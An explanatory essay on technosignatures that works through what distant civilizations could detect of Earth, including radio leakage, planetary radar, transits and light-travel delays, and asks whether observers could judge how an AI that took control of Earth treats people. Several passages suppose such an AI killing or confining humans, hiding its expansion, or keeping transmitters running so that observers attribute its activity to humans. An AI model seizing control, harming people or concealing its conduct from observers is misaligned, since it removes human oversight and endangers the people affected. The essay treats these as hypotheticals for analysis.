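# What distant civilizations could observe of events on Earth, including how an AI treats humanity

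## What the observer is trying to find out

If an artificial intelligence (AI) took control of Earth, could anyone living light-years away tell how it treated people? Most of the relevant research is in astronomy, especially the study of technosignatures, which are effects of technology that someone could measure from a distance, such as radio signals or industrial gases. Astronomers study technosignatures in the hope of finding other civilizations. Because Earth is the only technological planet they know of, they have also worked out how visible it would be from elsewhere.

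Some writers think the answer could matter to the AI itself. LessWrong contributors James_Miller and avturchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, proposed a broadcast asking any listening aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, which would give the AI a selfish reason to keep people alive and comfortable. The philosopher Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests more broadly that very advanced civilizations may share norms that a newcomer would be prudent to respect. For an AI to gain a reputation for treating people well, though, evidence of that treatment would have to cross interstellar space.

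The observer here is a civilization (or its AI) that studies Earth from another star. Its telescopes are like those humans have built or are planning, unless larger ones are specified.

### Detecting, describing and judging

The observer has three tasks, and it could succeed at one and fail at the next. The easiest is detecting that Earth has technology at all. Even this takes more than a strong signal, because the observer also has to rule out natural sources. Nitrogen dioxide, for instance, comes from car engines and power plants, but it also has natural sources, both biological and non-living.

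Describing the technology is harder. The observer would want to know what kind of machine produced the signal, how many such machines there are and what they are for. Detecting planetary radar, which astronomers use to bounce radio pulses off asteroids and planets, might not answer those questions. Radar carries farther than any other human signal, but Centauri Dreams' *Quantifying the Chances of a Technosignature* (2025) describes it as a "fleeting and non-repeating curiosity". Human searchers occasionally pick up similar one-off signals and do not know how to interpret them. An observer who recognized the pulses as artificial might still mistake them for messages to distant spacecraft. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) gives that example and supplies most of the distances quoted below.

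The last task is judging how people are treated, which is only very loosely connected to anything the observer can measure. A radio transmitter gives off the same waves whether a person or an AI operates it, and whether the people living nearby are content or miserable. Sheikh and colleagues tried to read human society from its technosignatures and found that several clues could be interpreted in more than one way. A fast rise in polluting gases, for example, could equally suggest reckless industry or terraforming, the deliberate re-engineering of a planet's environment by a well-coordinated society. They concluded that many different activities or earlier states of a planet could produce the same astronomical observation. Their exercise considered ordinary human life, with nobody in charge who might want to mislead observers.

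### Four histories to tell apart

"How it treated people" is too vague to compare with what a telescope could detect. Four simple histories, all beginning after an AI has taken control of Earth, make it more definite.

| History | Is technology running? | Are people alive? | Are they free and well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People thrive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People are alive but confined | Yes | Yes | No |
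| People are dead and industry runs on | Yes | No | – |
| People are dead and Earth is left quiet | No | No | – |

A method of observation helps answer the question about people only to the extent that its readings would differ between the four histories. If all four would produce the same reading, even a flawless measurement can't help the observer work out which one happened.

Technology is running in three of the table's four rows, including one where everyone is dead, so an observer who detects a working transmitter can rule out only the quiet Earth. A thriving population and a confined one look hardest to tell apart, since the same number of people might breathe, eat and use electricity in both cases.

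Silence is also a less reliable sign than the table suggests. Sheikh and colleagues point out that societies phase technologies out, sometimes because they are harmful, so a signature can fade while the society that made it is healthy. A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article suggested that a civilization that had avoided wrecking its biosphere might have no pollution, no obvious cities on the surface and very little radio emission. People could therefore thrive on an Earth that looks quiet from outside. An observer could also mistake a dead civilization for a living one. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, count passive remains among the things worth looking for, because the traces of a long-extinct civilization could survive over geological timescales. Some relics of industry might therefore still be there to find in the fourth history, even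 though nobody is alive and no technology is running.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) uses possible future Earths to work out how astronomers should look for technology on other planets, on the grounds that Earth, past and future, is still the main point of reference anyone has. The four histories apply the same approach to a narrower question.

### What light can carry

An observer that doesn't send a probe can learn about Earth only from light, including radio waves and infrared. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, or one light-year per year, so an observer 100 light-years away sees Earth as it was 100 years ago.

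Light also thins out as it spreads. Imagine a series of ever larger spheres centred on the Sun. The same total power passes through each of them, but a sphere of radius *d* has an area of 4π*d*², so the power crossing each square metre is

F = L / 4πd²

where *L* is the power the source gives off and *F* is its apparent brightness. Astronomers call this the inverse-square law. At twice the distance a source looks four times fainter, and at three times the distance it looks nine times fainter. Penn State's *Luminosity and Apparent Brightness* gives the worked case of sunlight at Earth: 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts, spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, comes to 1,379 watts per square metre. Ten light-years is about 632,000 times farther out. Dividing by the square of that number leaves roughly 3.4 billionths of a watt per square metre.

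The Sun would be the bright object in a distant observer's picture. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and reflects about a third of that. At ten light-years, one or two reflected photons (the smallest units of light) would reach each square metre of mirror per second. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope of about six metres for imaging Earth-like planets, would collect a few dozen photons a second from an Earth at that distance, before losses inside the instrument. The light from oceans, cities and clouds would be blended into a single point, right beside a star several billion times brighter.

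An observer can still learn a good deal from a point of light by sorting it by wavelength into a spectrum. Each gas absorbs its own pattern of wavelengths, so light that has passed through an atmosphere arrives with certain colours dimmed or nearly missing. NASA's *Spectroscopy 101* explains that the pattern identifies the gas, and the strength of the absorption gives an idea of how much of it there is. But if only a few dozen photons arrive per second, sorting them into a hundred wavelength bins leaves less than one per second in each, on average.

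So the observer must wait, and how long depends on the noise. Photons arrive at random, and a count of *n* photons typically fluctuates by about the square root of *n*. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the signal with that fluctuation and with anything else the detector picks up. If the observer counts 25 photons and nothing else interferes, the noise is 5 and the ratio is also 5. *Signal, Noise and Detection* (Hainaut, 2005) gives a rule of thumb that a ratio of 5 means a measurement good to about 20%, while a measurement good to 1% needs a ratio of 100, which in this example would take 10,000 photons. A ratio of 5 is respectable evidence that a gas is present, but it is too low to reveal a 10% change in the amount.

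Astronomers call the time a telescope spends collecting signal from one target the integration time. Hainaut shows that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of this time, so doubling the ratio takes four times as long. When a faint source sits against a brighter background, as a planet beside its star usually does, the ratio is proportional to √*t* / *d*², where *t* is the integration time and *d* is the distance. To keep the ratio steady, the integration time has to rise with the fourth power of the distance. An observation that takes 300 hours from one star would take 4,800 hours, or 200 days, with the same telescope from a star twice as far away. A larger mirror shortens the integration time because it catches more photons per second.

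### Earth's signals against Earth's instruments

Before 2025, researchers had studied many technosignatures one at a time, often assuming civilizations much more powerful than humanity or telescopes that existed only as concepts. This made the results hard to compare. Sheikh and colleagues avoided these assumptions by giving both the observer and the observed civilization human-level technology. They ask the reader to imagine a spaceship carrying humanity's best instruments towards a mirror image of Earth, and to consider which signs of technology the crew would detect first and which would stay hidden until the ship was almost there.

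The study borrows a unit called the ichnoscale, which gives the size of a technosignature as a multiple of the same signature on present-day Earth. A planet with ten times Earth's city lighting would score 10 for city lights. Sheikh and colleagues set the value to 1, so the signals match those of present-day Earth, and they assumed detectors at the same level of technology. "Present-day" means 2024, with some allowance for instruments already in development, such as the Habitable Worlds Observatory and the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope. For each signature, they calculated the greatest distance at which the best available instrument would reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.

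The detection distances range from 8,600 kilometres, for a metal lander on the Moon viewed with the kind of camera that now orbits there, to 12,000 light-years, for planetary radar. The larger distance is about thirteen trillion times the smaller. Eight of the twelve entries are undetectable from as far away as Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.25 light-years, and only two are detectable from beyond six light-years.

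The study behind these figures uses the same detection threshold throughout, but allows one hour of observation for radio signals, ten for lasers and 300 for gases in the atmosphere. More importantly, Sheikh and colleagues chose the strongest version of each signature in recorded history, even where it no longer exists. The radar is that of the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, and the pollution level is that of 1980. The modelled atmosphere has no clouds. Because the calculation combines humanity's most conspicuous signatures from different times, most of the distances are best read as upper limits for a civilization with 2024 instruments.

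The distances also cover only detection, and only part of it. Sheikh and colleagues state that they did not consider how hard it would be to tell a technosignature from a natural process that resembles it. A given distance means that the signal would stand out from the noise there, whether or not anyone could interpret it.

### Observers with better telescopes

Sheikh and colleagues accept the objection that any civilization humans find, or that finds them, will probably be much older than humanity. They also agree that the easiest civilizations to detect would be those using technology far beyond anything on Earth. They kept to human-level technology so that they could compare very different signatures on one scale and engineers could check every assumption about the equipment. They also wanted to cover a universe in which enormous energy use and travel between stars never become practical.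 They think it would misinterpret the work to use the results as the only framework for permanently ruling particular technosignatures in or out.

The objection has more force here than in an ordinary search for aliens. An AI worried about its reputation would worry most about observers able to reward or punish it across interstellar distances, and it is hard to imagine such observers relying on a six-metre telescope. According to Scientific American's *If Aliens Looked at Earth from Far Away, What Might They See?*, no physical law forbids a telescope large enough to take a detailed picture of a planet from many light-years away. For these observers, the 2025 distances are closer to a minimum. The sections on heat and imaging therefore assume better instruments, including telescopes that use the Sun's gravity as a lens and probes that travel to the solar system.

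Telescopes could improve, but Earth's signals could also become stronger. Sheikh and colleagues left out everything humans have not yet built, such as giant structures around the Sun, and an AI might build some of them given a few centuries. It might also let Earth's present signals fade, which would leave an observer with less evidence than Earth's signals provided in 2024.

Better equipment cannot make signals arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Sheikh and colleagues note that their two longest detection distances, for planetary radar and for the transmitters that talk to distant spacecraft, are greater in light-years than the number of years those systems have been transmitting. Their signals have therefore not yet reached those distances.

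## Working out which years of Earth's history the light shows

An observer *d* light-years away sees Earth as it was *d* years ago. Any response, whether a message or a weapon, needs at least another *d* years to reach Earth, so it arrives at least 2*d* years after the event that prompted it. The table shows the results for December 2026. Astronomers often measure distance in parsecs, and one parsec is 3.26 light-years.

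| Distance in light-years | Example | Earth as the observer sees it | Earliest reply to an event in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Proxima Centauri | September 2022 | 2035 |
| 32.6 | A star 10 parsecs away | Spring 1994 | 2092 |
| 65 | A star 20 parsecs away | December 1961 | 2156 |
| 12,000 | The farthest that human-level instruments could detect planetary radar | About 10,000 BC, near the end of the last ice age | About AD 26,000 |
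| 2.5 million | The Andromeda galaxy | The time of early stone tools | About 5 million years from now |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and light that left Earth that day won't reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, until early 2027. No star other than the Sun has yet received light that left Earth after ChatGPT's release.

If an AI takes control of Earth in year *T*, the first light from its rule reaches the observer in *T* + *d*, and the earliest possible reply reaches Earth in *T* + 2*d*. In year *Y*, the observer has seen *Y* − *d* − *T* years of that rule, or none if this number is negative. At 65 light-years, an observer that watched for 50 years before deciding how to respond could not get a response to Earth until *T* + 180, which is a long wait for an AI that cares mainly about the near future.

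The observer has to calculate the date from the distance, so any error in the distance carries over to the date. Knowing the distance to within 1% dates the light to within a year at 100 light-years, but only to within 120 years at 12,000. Intervals between events are easier to measure, because all the light travels practically the same distance. If a gas vanishes from Earth's air over ten years, the observer also sees it vanish over ten years. The observer could therefore know the pace and order of events quite well while being unsure which century they belong to.

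### Stars that the light has reached

Humans have been sending radio waves into space for about 100 years. *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth* (Kaltenegger and Faherty, 2021) uses a catalogue of 302,197 stars within 326 light-years. If those stars are evenly spread, roughly 9,000 of them are within 100 light-years, close enough for light from the start of the radio age to have reached them. At the same density, light showing a newly installed AI's first actions would have reached about nine stars after 10 years and 1,100 after 50. Nobody knows whether anyone lives around any of these stars.

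From some of these stars, an observer could see Earth cross in front of the Sun. During this crossing, called a transit, the Sun dims slightly and a little of its light filters through Earth's atmosphere. Earth's transits are visible only from a strip of sky about half a degree wide, centred on the plane of Earth's orbit, and stars drift in and out of it. Kaltenegger and Faherty traced these movements and found that 1,715 stars within 326 light-years have been in the strip at some time in the past 5,000 years, and that another 319 will enter it in the next 5,000. The strip now holds 1,402 stars, fewer than one in 200 of those in the catalogue. Earth's radio waves have passed 75 of the 1,715, and 46 of those 75 are still in the strip.

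Observers near a star can be in position to see Earth transit the Sun before light from modern Earth has reached them. Kaltenegger and Faherty count 1,424 stars that have been in that position at some point since 1784, the date they use for the steam engine and the start of human influence on the climate. But light from 1784 has travelled only about 240 light-years. An observer 300 light-years away is still seeing transits from the 1720s, and if the stars are evenly spread, light from the industrial age has yet to reach around six in ten of the 1,424.

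Individual stars also move in and out of the strip from which Earth's transits are visible. The transits were visible from Ross 128, 11 light-years away, for more than 2,000 years, until about 900 years ago. Wolf 359, at 7.9 light-years, entered the strip only about 50 years ago and will stay for roughly another four centuries. Transits will be visible from Teegarden's Star, at 12.5 light-years, from 2044 to 2496 according to *The CARMENES search for exoplanets around M dwarfs* (2019), while Kaltenegger and Faherty put the star's entry a few years later. If the first transit is visible there in 2044, it will show Earth as it was in about 2031.

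Even a well-placed observer sees Earth transit the Sun only once a year, for about 13 hours at most. Observers outside the strip where transits are visible could still try to photograph Earth beside the Sun.

### Stars behind the spacecraft

NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large radio dishes, sends commands to distant spacecraft in narrow beams. Most of each beam misses the spacecraft and continues into space. Derrick and Isaacson (2023), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, worked out which stars lie behind Voyager 1 and 2, Pioneer 10 and 11, and New Horizons. They followed each spacecraft's path across the sky, searched a circle as wide as the beam around each position, and calculated where the stars would be when the signal arrived. For simplicity, they assumed that the dishes transmitted continuously, although the actual transmissions were intermittent.

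By January 2023 the beams had reached four objects. One is a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, about 28 light-years away. A transmission sent towards Pioneer 10 in about 1974 reached it in 2002, so a reply could arrive in 2029, the earliest date for any of the beams. Beams meant for Voyager 2 reached a brown dwarf (a body too small to shine as an ordinary star) and a small red star in 2007, and replies could arrive in 2031 and 2033. A Pioneer 11 beam reached another small star in 2018, and a reply could arrive no earlier than 2058. Replies to the Voyager 1 beams could not arrive before 2109, and replies to the New Horizons beams could not arrive before 2232.

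A reply in 2029 would be answering a spacecraft command from 1974. It could not express any view about AI.

These beams are stronger than ordinary radio leakage, and by the time they reach another star they are wide enough to cover all its planets. But the star stays in the beam only briefly. Derrick and Isaacson estimate three and a half days for the white dwarf and 49 days for the brown dwarf. The first star behind New Horizons will be in the beam for about 22 seconds.

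### More observers, but worse evidence

The number of possible observers rises quickly with distance from Earth, because the number of stars grows with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance takes in eight times as many stars. But more distant observers would receive older and fainter light from Earth, and would need much longer to collect the same evidence with the same telescope.

Long measurements also blur the dates. Suppose a telescope needs 300 hours to detect some gas from ten light-years away. Against a brighter background, the integration time rises with the fourth power of the distance, so the same detection from 100 light-years would take three million hours, or about 340 years. The result would be an average over that whole period of Earth's history, and a takeover, a massacre and a recovery could all fall within a single reading. The observer would need a much larger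 telescope to follow events decade by decade from that distance.

A signal's detail is also lost at shorter distances than the signal itself. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, examined Cosmic Call 1, a message that a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent in 1999 to stars between 32 and 70 light-years away. They calculated that an identical dish could read the message only within about 3 light-years, which is closer than any star except the Sun. By adding up four hours of signal, the dish could detect the message's energy from 108 light-years away, but this process destroys the content. Listeners at the target stars with equipment like the sender's might therefore notice the transmission but be unable to read it.

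### Light that has already left

An AI cannot take back light that has already left Earth or send a correction that overtakes it, because nothing travels faster than light. If it killed a billion people in its first month and then looked after the survivors for a thousand years, the light from that month would reach every observer before any light from the better years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a paper on the limits of what anyone can see or affect, notes that light from today's television broadcasts will keep travelling outwards indefinitely, though it may become too faint and stretched to detect.

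Light from any given year also passes each observer only once. If a civilization 65 light-years away builds its first good telescope in *T* + 100, it will have missed the first 35 years of the AI's rule. The AI would have no obvious way to know which observers had started watching in time.

Light that left Earth before the takeover cannot show what happened afterwards. In *T* + 30, the same observer sees Earth as it was 35 years before the takeover. It might see a polluted planet with many radio transmitters, but the people there could go on to thrive, be confined or die, and a sharper image would not show which. The observer may also not know *T*. If the AI kept the same power stations and transmitters running, the observer could attribute the AI's first decades of activity to humans.

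### How much warning an expanding AI gives

So far the AI has stayed at home. If it sends out probes, an observer may learn about the takeover only shortly before they arrive. Let *v* be the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Light covers the distance in *d* years and the probes take *d*/*v* years, so if they leave in the year of the takeover, the observer's warning in years is

warning = *d*/*v* − *d*

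For an observer 100 light-years away:

| Probe speed (fraction of light speed) | Journey time | Warning | Distance the probes have covered when the takeover becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 years | 100 years | 50 light-years |
| 0.9 | 111 years | 11 years | 90 light-years |
| 0.99 | 101 years | 1 year | 99 light-years |

The warning is also the most time the observer can have spent watching how the AI behaves before the probes arrive. If the probes travel at 0.99 of light speed, an observer 100 light-years away would have seen one year of life under the AI. That is very little time to judge how it treats people, especially if a single measurement takes longer than a year.

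If the AI waits before launching, the observer can see that many more years of Earth's history. The AI could also hide its expansion. Ord describes a civilization that spreads quietly from galaxy to galaxy and delays any activity visible from a distance until the light from that activity could no longer arrive before the civilization does. Other civilizations would see nothing until it reached their own galaxies. The delay would waste some starlight, but Ord thinks a patient civilization might consider the loss small.

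### Grabby aliens

One well-known model of life in the universe centers on expansion at these speeds. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilization "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. They use the idea to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

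Hanson and colleagues argue that humans are early, even though 13.8 billion years have passed since the Big Bang. Their argument relies on "hard steps", stages of evolution so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligent life needs *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take six as a middle estimate, which gives a planet with twice as much time 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last about two thousand times longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should appear around such stars in the far future. To explain why humans appeared so soon, Hanson and colleagues propose a deadline. They suggest that grabby civilizations will fill the universe long before then, leaving no empty space where new civilizations can arise. If so, any civilization that sees an apparently empty sky must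 have arrived early.

The model needs only three numbers: the power *n*, how often grabby civilizations arise, and how fast they expand. The speed estimate relies on the same reasoning as the warning times above. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, yet astronomers see no such regions. If the aliens expanded slowly, their light would arrive long before they did, and the altered regions would look enormous from Earth. If they expand at close to light speed, they reach most places soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the speed is more than half that of light. Humanity's descendants could meet such a civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

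An AI that took over Earth and began to spread could become a grabby civilization. The model also suggests that few neighbours would be watching it. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 quiet civilizations arise for every grabby one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio must exceed ten million, even if each civilization lasts a million years. If the true ratio is much lower, the thousands of nearby stars probably have no inhabitants, and the most likely observers are grabby civilizations hundreds of millions of light-years away. Earth looks 900 trillion times fainter from 300 million light-years than from ten. If the AI expanded at three-quarters of light speed, light from the start of its expansion would reach observers at that distance about 100 million years before its probes did,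 ignoring the expansion of space, but they would probably learn more from the probes than from looking at Earth.

All this depends on assumptions that people can reasonably reject, and Hanson and colleagues call their own model "plausibly over-simplified". A rival explanation is that planets around small stars are rarely habitable, perhaps because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Humans would then not be especially early, and there would be much less to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life has to follow a path close to Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems.

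Researchers also disagree about whether anyone would notice the expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees with part of the model but argues that machines could spread without leaving a conspicuous mark, so the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanson and colleagues similarly say that if the changes are too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, the empty sky is no longer evidence of how fast the aliens expand.

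*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests an older explanation for the silence, which is that civilizations may be destroyed if they advertise themselves, or may stay quiet because they fear this. This would be bad news for an AI that hoped nobody was watching, because nearby observers could have good reasons to hide. The grabby aliens model makes nearby observers look unlikely, but it is too uncertain for an AI to rule them out.

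### The farthest the light can go

Observers in some galaxies will never see what happens on Earth from now on. Ord calculates that if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light now reaching us from galaxies there has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength.

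About 20 billion galaxies lie inside the boundary, less than 5% of those that humans can observe, and roughly three cross it each year. If the takeover happened a thousand years from now instead of today, about 3,000 fewer galaxies could in principle see it. A reply could reach Earth only from galaxies within about 8.2 billion light-years, half the distance to the boundary.

These distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), a review of recent galaxy measurements, found that the data mildly to moderately favor dark energy that changes over time but don't rule out a constant density. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration was continuing. In November, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) described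 new hints that dark energy is weakening, with a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. A small change in dark energy would leave Ord's limits roughly as they are. If the acceleration stopped permanently and the universe kept expanding, there would be no fixed boundary, and light from Earth could keep reaching new galaxies forever.

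## Listening for radio signals

Radio leakage is the power that escapes into space from transmitters meant for use on or near Earth. In 1978 the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan and two colleagues asked what a distant listener could learn from it. The strongest leakage at the time came from military radar and television stations. *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers* (Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur, 2023) reports that Sullivan's team concluded a listener could work out how fast Earth rotates, how it orbits the Sun and where its transmitters stand. The listener might also learn something about the atmosphere, and possibly a little about human culture.

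A television mast sends most of its power towards the horizon, because that is where the viewers are. A distant observer therefore receives the strongest signal from a station when it is at the edge of Earth's disc, either coming into view or about to disappear. The pattern repeats every 23 hours and 56 minutes, so even without an image of Earth, the observer could work out its rotation period. The order in which stations appear would also show how they are arranged from east to west.

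The observer can work out Earth's orbit from the stations' frequencies. Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so a station broadcasting at 100 megahertz can seem to drift up and down by as much as 10 kilohertz over a year. Earth's rotation adds a daily shift of up to about 155 hertz for a station on the equator. The shift is smaller nearer the poles, where the ground moves more slowly, so its size helps to determine the station's latitude. *Rotational Doppler Cartography of Technosignatures on Unresolved Planets (2026)* simulates this effect for Earth and finds that a planet's transmitters can be mapped even when the planet is seen as a single point.

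Such a map shows where people live only to the extent that transmitters are near them. The simulation places transmitters in proportion to population, which is reasonable for Earth today. If an AI built its transmitters around mines and power stations, the same technique would map those sites, and an observer who assumed that transmitters mark cities would misread the map.

### How far a signal carries

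How far away a transmitter can be detected depends partly on how tightly it focuses its power. Engineers account for this with the effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP), the power a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright as the focused one does from inside its beam. By the inverse-square law, an observer in the beam at distance *d* receives EIRP / (4π*d*²) watts per square metre.

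The receiver also produces noise of its own. Radio astronomers express it as the brightness of an imaginary source in the sky that would add the same amount of power, and they measure it in janskys (10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz). If the noise level is *N*, a channel Δν hertz wide contains *N* × Δν of noise. The observer can subtract the average, so only the random fluctuations matter. During an integration time τ, the receiver makes roughly Δν × τ independent measurements, and averaging them shrinks the fluctuations by the square root of that number. What remains is *N* × √(Δν/τ). Dividing the signal by this gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and rearranging for distance gives

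d² = EIRP / (4π × SNR × N) × √(τ / Δν)

The planetary radar at Arecibo, the strongest transmitter anyone has built, had an EIRP of 20 trillion watts. For the observer's receiver, Sheikh and colleagues use the Square Kilometre Array's 197 mid-frequency dishes, with a noise level of 1.5 janskys. They assume one hour of observation, a channel 0.01 hertz wide and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The calculation then runs as follows:

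- √(3,600 / 0.01) = 600
- 4π × 5 × 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ = 9.4 × 10⁻²⁵
- d² = (2 × 10¹³ / 9.4 × 10⁻²⁵) × 600 = 1.27 × 10⁴⁰ square metres
- d = 1.13 × 10²⁰ metres, or about 11,900 light-years

Sheikh and colleagues round this to 12,000. The figure applies only if the beam stays on the observer for the full hour. They also leave out the changing Doppler shift. Earth's rotation can make a radar tone drift by about 0.25 hertz per second, so the tone would cross a 0.01-hertz channel in about 0.04 seconds unless the observer corrected for the drift.

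The range at which a signal can be detected grows with the square root of the EIRP but, as with any faint source against a brighter background, only with the fourth root of the integration time. A wider bandwidth shortens the range. If Arecibo had spread its 20 trillion watts over 20 megahertz, the width of a mobile-phone channel, its range would have dropped from 11,900 light-years to 56.

| Transmitter | EIRP | Bandwidth | Published distance (light-years) | Distance from the stated inputs (light-years) |
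|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo planetary radar | 20 trillion watts | 0.01 Hz | 12,000 | 11,900 |
| Deep Space Network | 965 million watts | 0.01 Hz | 65 | 83 |
| Mobile-phone masts | 4 billion watts | 20 MHz | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Voyager's transmitter | 1.32 million watts | 1 Hz | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Two of the detection ranges in the February 2025 preprint don't follow from the inputs given with them. The formula gives 83 light-years for the Deep Space Network, not the stated 65, and 0.80 for phone masts, not 4.0. Saide and colleagues' sensitivity limit for a different telescope independently supports the lower mast figure, since it also comes to 0.8 light-years when scaled to the same array and observing time. With either figure, the masts are undetectable from the nearest star.

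In *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) calculate that one of the network's 70-metre dishes concentrates its power about 21 million times. A typical 20-kilowatt transmission would therefore have an EIRP of 420 billion watts. This is more than 400 times the figure in the table, although Fan and Wright also co-authored the study that the table comes from.

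Fan and colleagues still calculate a range of only 23 light-years, assuming a signal 1,000 hertz wide and 30 minutes of observation with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. With their EIRP, the larger array and a full hour of observation, the range is 97 light-years for the same signal, or about 1,700 if all the power went into a tone 0.01 hertz wide. The published figure of 65 light-years therefore looks too low.

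### When the beam points at the observer

Fan and colleagues also examined how often an observer would be in one of these beams. They took the network's schedules from 2005 through 2024, worked out where each spacecraft was, and mapped where the dishes had pointed. In those twenty years the beams covered about 15% of the sky.

A random direction received about 39 seconds of transmission a year. The strip of sky from which Earth's transits are visible received 13 minutes a year, because most spacecraft stay close to the plane in which the planets orbit. An observer who saw Mars almost exactly in line with Earth would have received far more, because the network was transmitting to within two arcminutes of Mars (about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width) 77% of the time.

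Fan and colleagues put the chance of catching a transmission at about 12% when Earth lies behind any other planet, compared with roughly one in a million at a random moment. An observer who knew the planets' orbits could therefore plan when to listen. They list 128 known systems of stars or brown dwarfs, all within 23 light-years, where a listener with human-level equipment might detect a transmission.

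This observer could learn something about activity in the solar system from the timing and direction of the beams. A steady stream of transmissions towards Mars suggests equipment there that needs instructions. The network is already used mostly to communicate with machines, though, and an AI running its own mines on Mars might produce much the same traffic as a human space agency.

### Phone masts and airport radar

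Leakage reaches far more of the sky than these beams, but it is much fainter. Saide and colleagues modelled the leakage from mobile-phone masts using a crowdsourced database with more than 30 million entries. They divided the land into squares 20 degrees across and treated the masts in each square as one transmitter aimed at the horizon. They then calculated the total power leaking towards three nearby stars as Earth turned.

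The highest peak in the simulation was 4 billion watts, towards HD 95735, a red dwarf about 8.3 light-years away. It occurred as the east coast of China reached the edge of Earth's disc. The peaks towards Barnard's Star came mainly from western Europe and East Asia. The simulation left out the phones, which Saide and colleagues estimate to be about ten times weaker than the masts.

The Green Bank Telescope would not detect any of this from ten light-years away. In five minutes of observation, it could detect only a source of at least 14 trillion watts, about 3,600 times the strongest peak of 4 billion watts. To detect that peak, the telescope would have to be within about 0.17 light-years of Earth. Even the full Square Kilometre Array, listening for several hours, would fall short by a factor of 75 at ten light-years. These shortfalls are large, though Sheikh and colleagues think the 4 billion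 watts is probably an underestimate because it doesn't fully account for how the masts beam their power.

Radar may be detectable from much farther away. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), the world's airport radars had a combined signal of 2 × 10¹⁵ watts in preliminary simulations by Saide and his University of Manchester colleague Michael Garrett. A telescope like Green Bank's could detect that from 200 light-years away. Military radar sweeps the sky with a signal that peaks at about 10¹⁴ watts and can look up to a hundred times stronger from some places than from others. Saide said the military pattern would look "clearly artificial".

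The airport figure is a hundred times humanity's total energy consumption, so it makes sense only as an effective power, which takes into account how concentrated the beams are. It also conflicts with other estimates. Sheikh and colleagues left airport and military radar out of their comparison because they judged its EIRP to lie between those of the Deep Space Network and the phone masts. The new airport figure is 500,000 times that of the masts. As of May 2026 the full radar paper was still in preparation, so its assumptions are hard to check.

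The number of stars in range depends on which estimate is right. If the stars within 326 light-years are evenly spread, about 70,000 of them lie within 200 light-years of Earth, and only the Sun lies within 0.8 light-years.

### Adding up the leakage

An observer could also look for the combined radio emission of all a planet's transmitters rather than for individual ones. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, proposes this as a way for humans to find other civilizations. Millions of unrelated transmitters at many frequencies add up to a faint hiss, which searches for narrow signals discard as noise. But because the hiss covers a wide band, it hardly changes when the planet's motion shifts its frequency, so astronomers can combine data from hundreds of hours of observation.

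Garrett puts Earth's present radio leakage at about 400 watts per hertz and assumes that leakage rises in proportion to energy use. He finds that a worldwide network of linked radio telescopes, including the completed Square Kilometre Array, could in 1,000 hours detect a civilization that uses a thousand times as much energy as ours from about 326 light-years away. With the same observing time, the network could detect Earth's present leakage from only about ten light-years away.

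The observer would still have to show that the hiss was artificial, since the sky is full of distant galaxies that also appear as faint radio sources. Garrett suggests several checks. A planet's hiss should move across the sky with a nearby star while staying slightly to one side of it, and it should rise and fall with the planet's day. Its spectrum should have abrupt edges where regulators have assigned bands to particular uses, whereas most natural sources vary smoothly with frequency. No single check would be enough, but a source that passed all of them would be good evidence of technology.

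An AI that multiplied Earth's energy use could become much easier to detect by radio if its machines leaked signals as human ones do. Garrett's proportional rule is a guess that they would, and his account of recent history shows how quickly transmission practices change.

### Detecting and decoding

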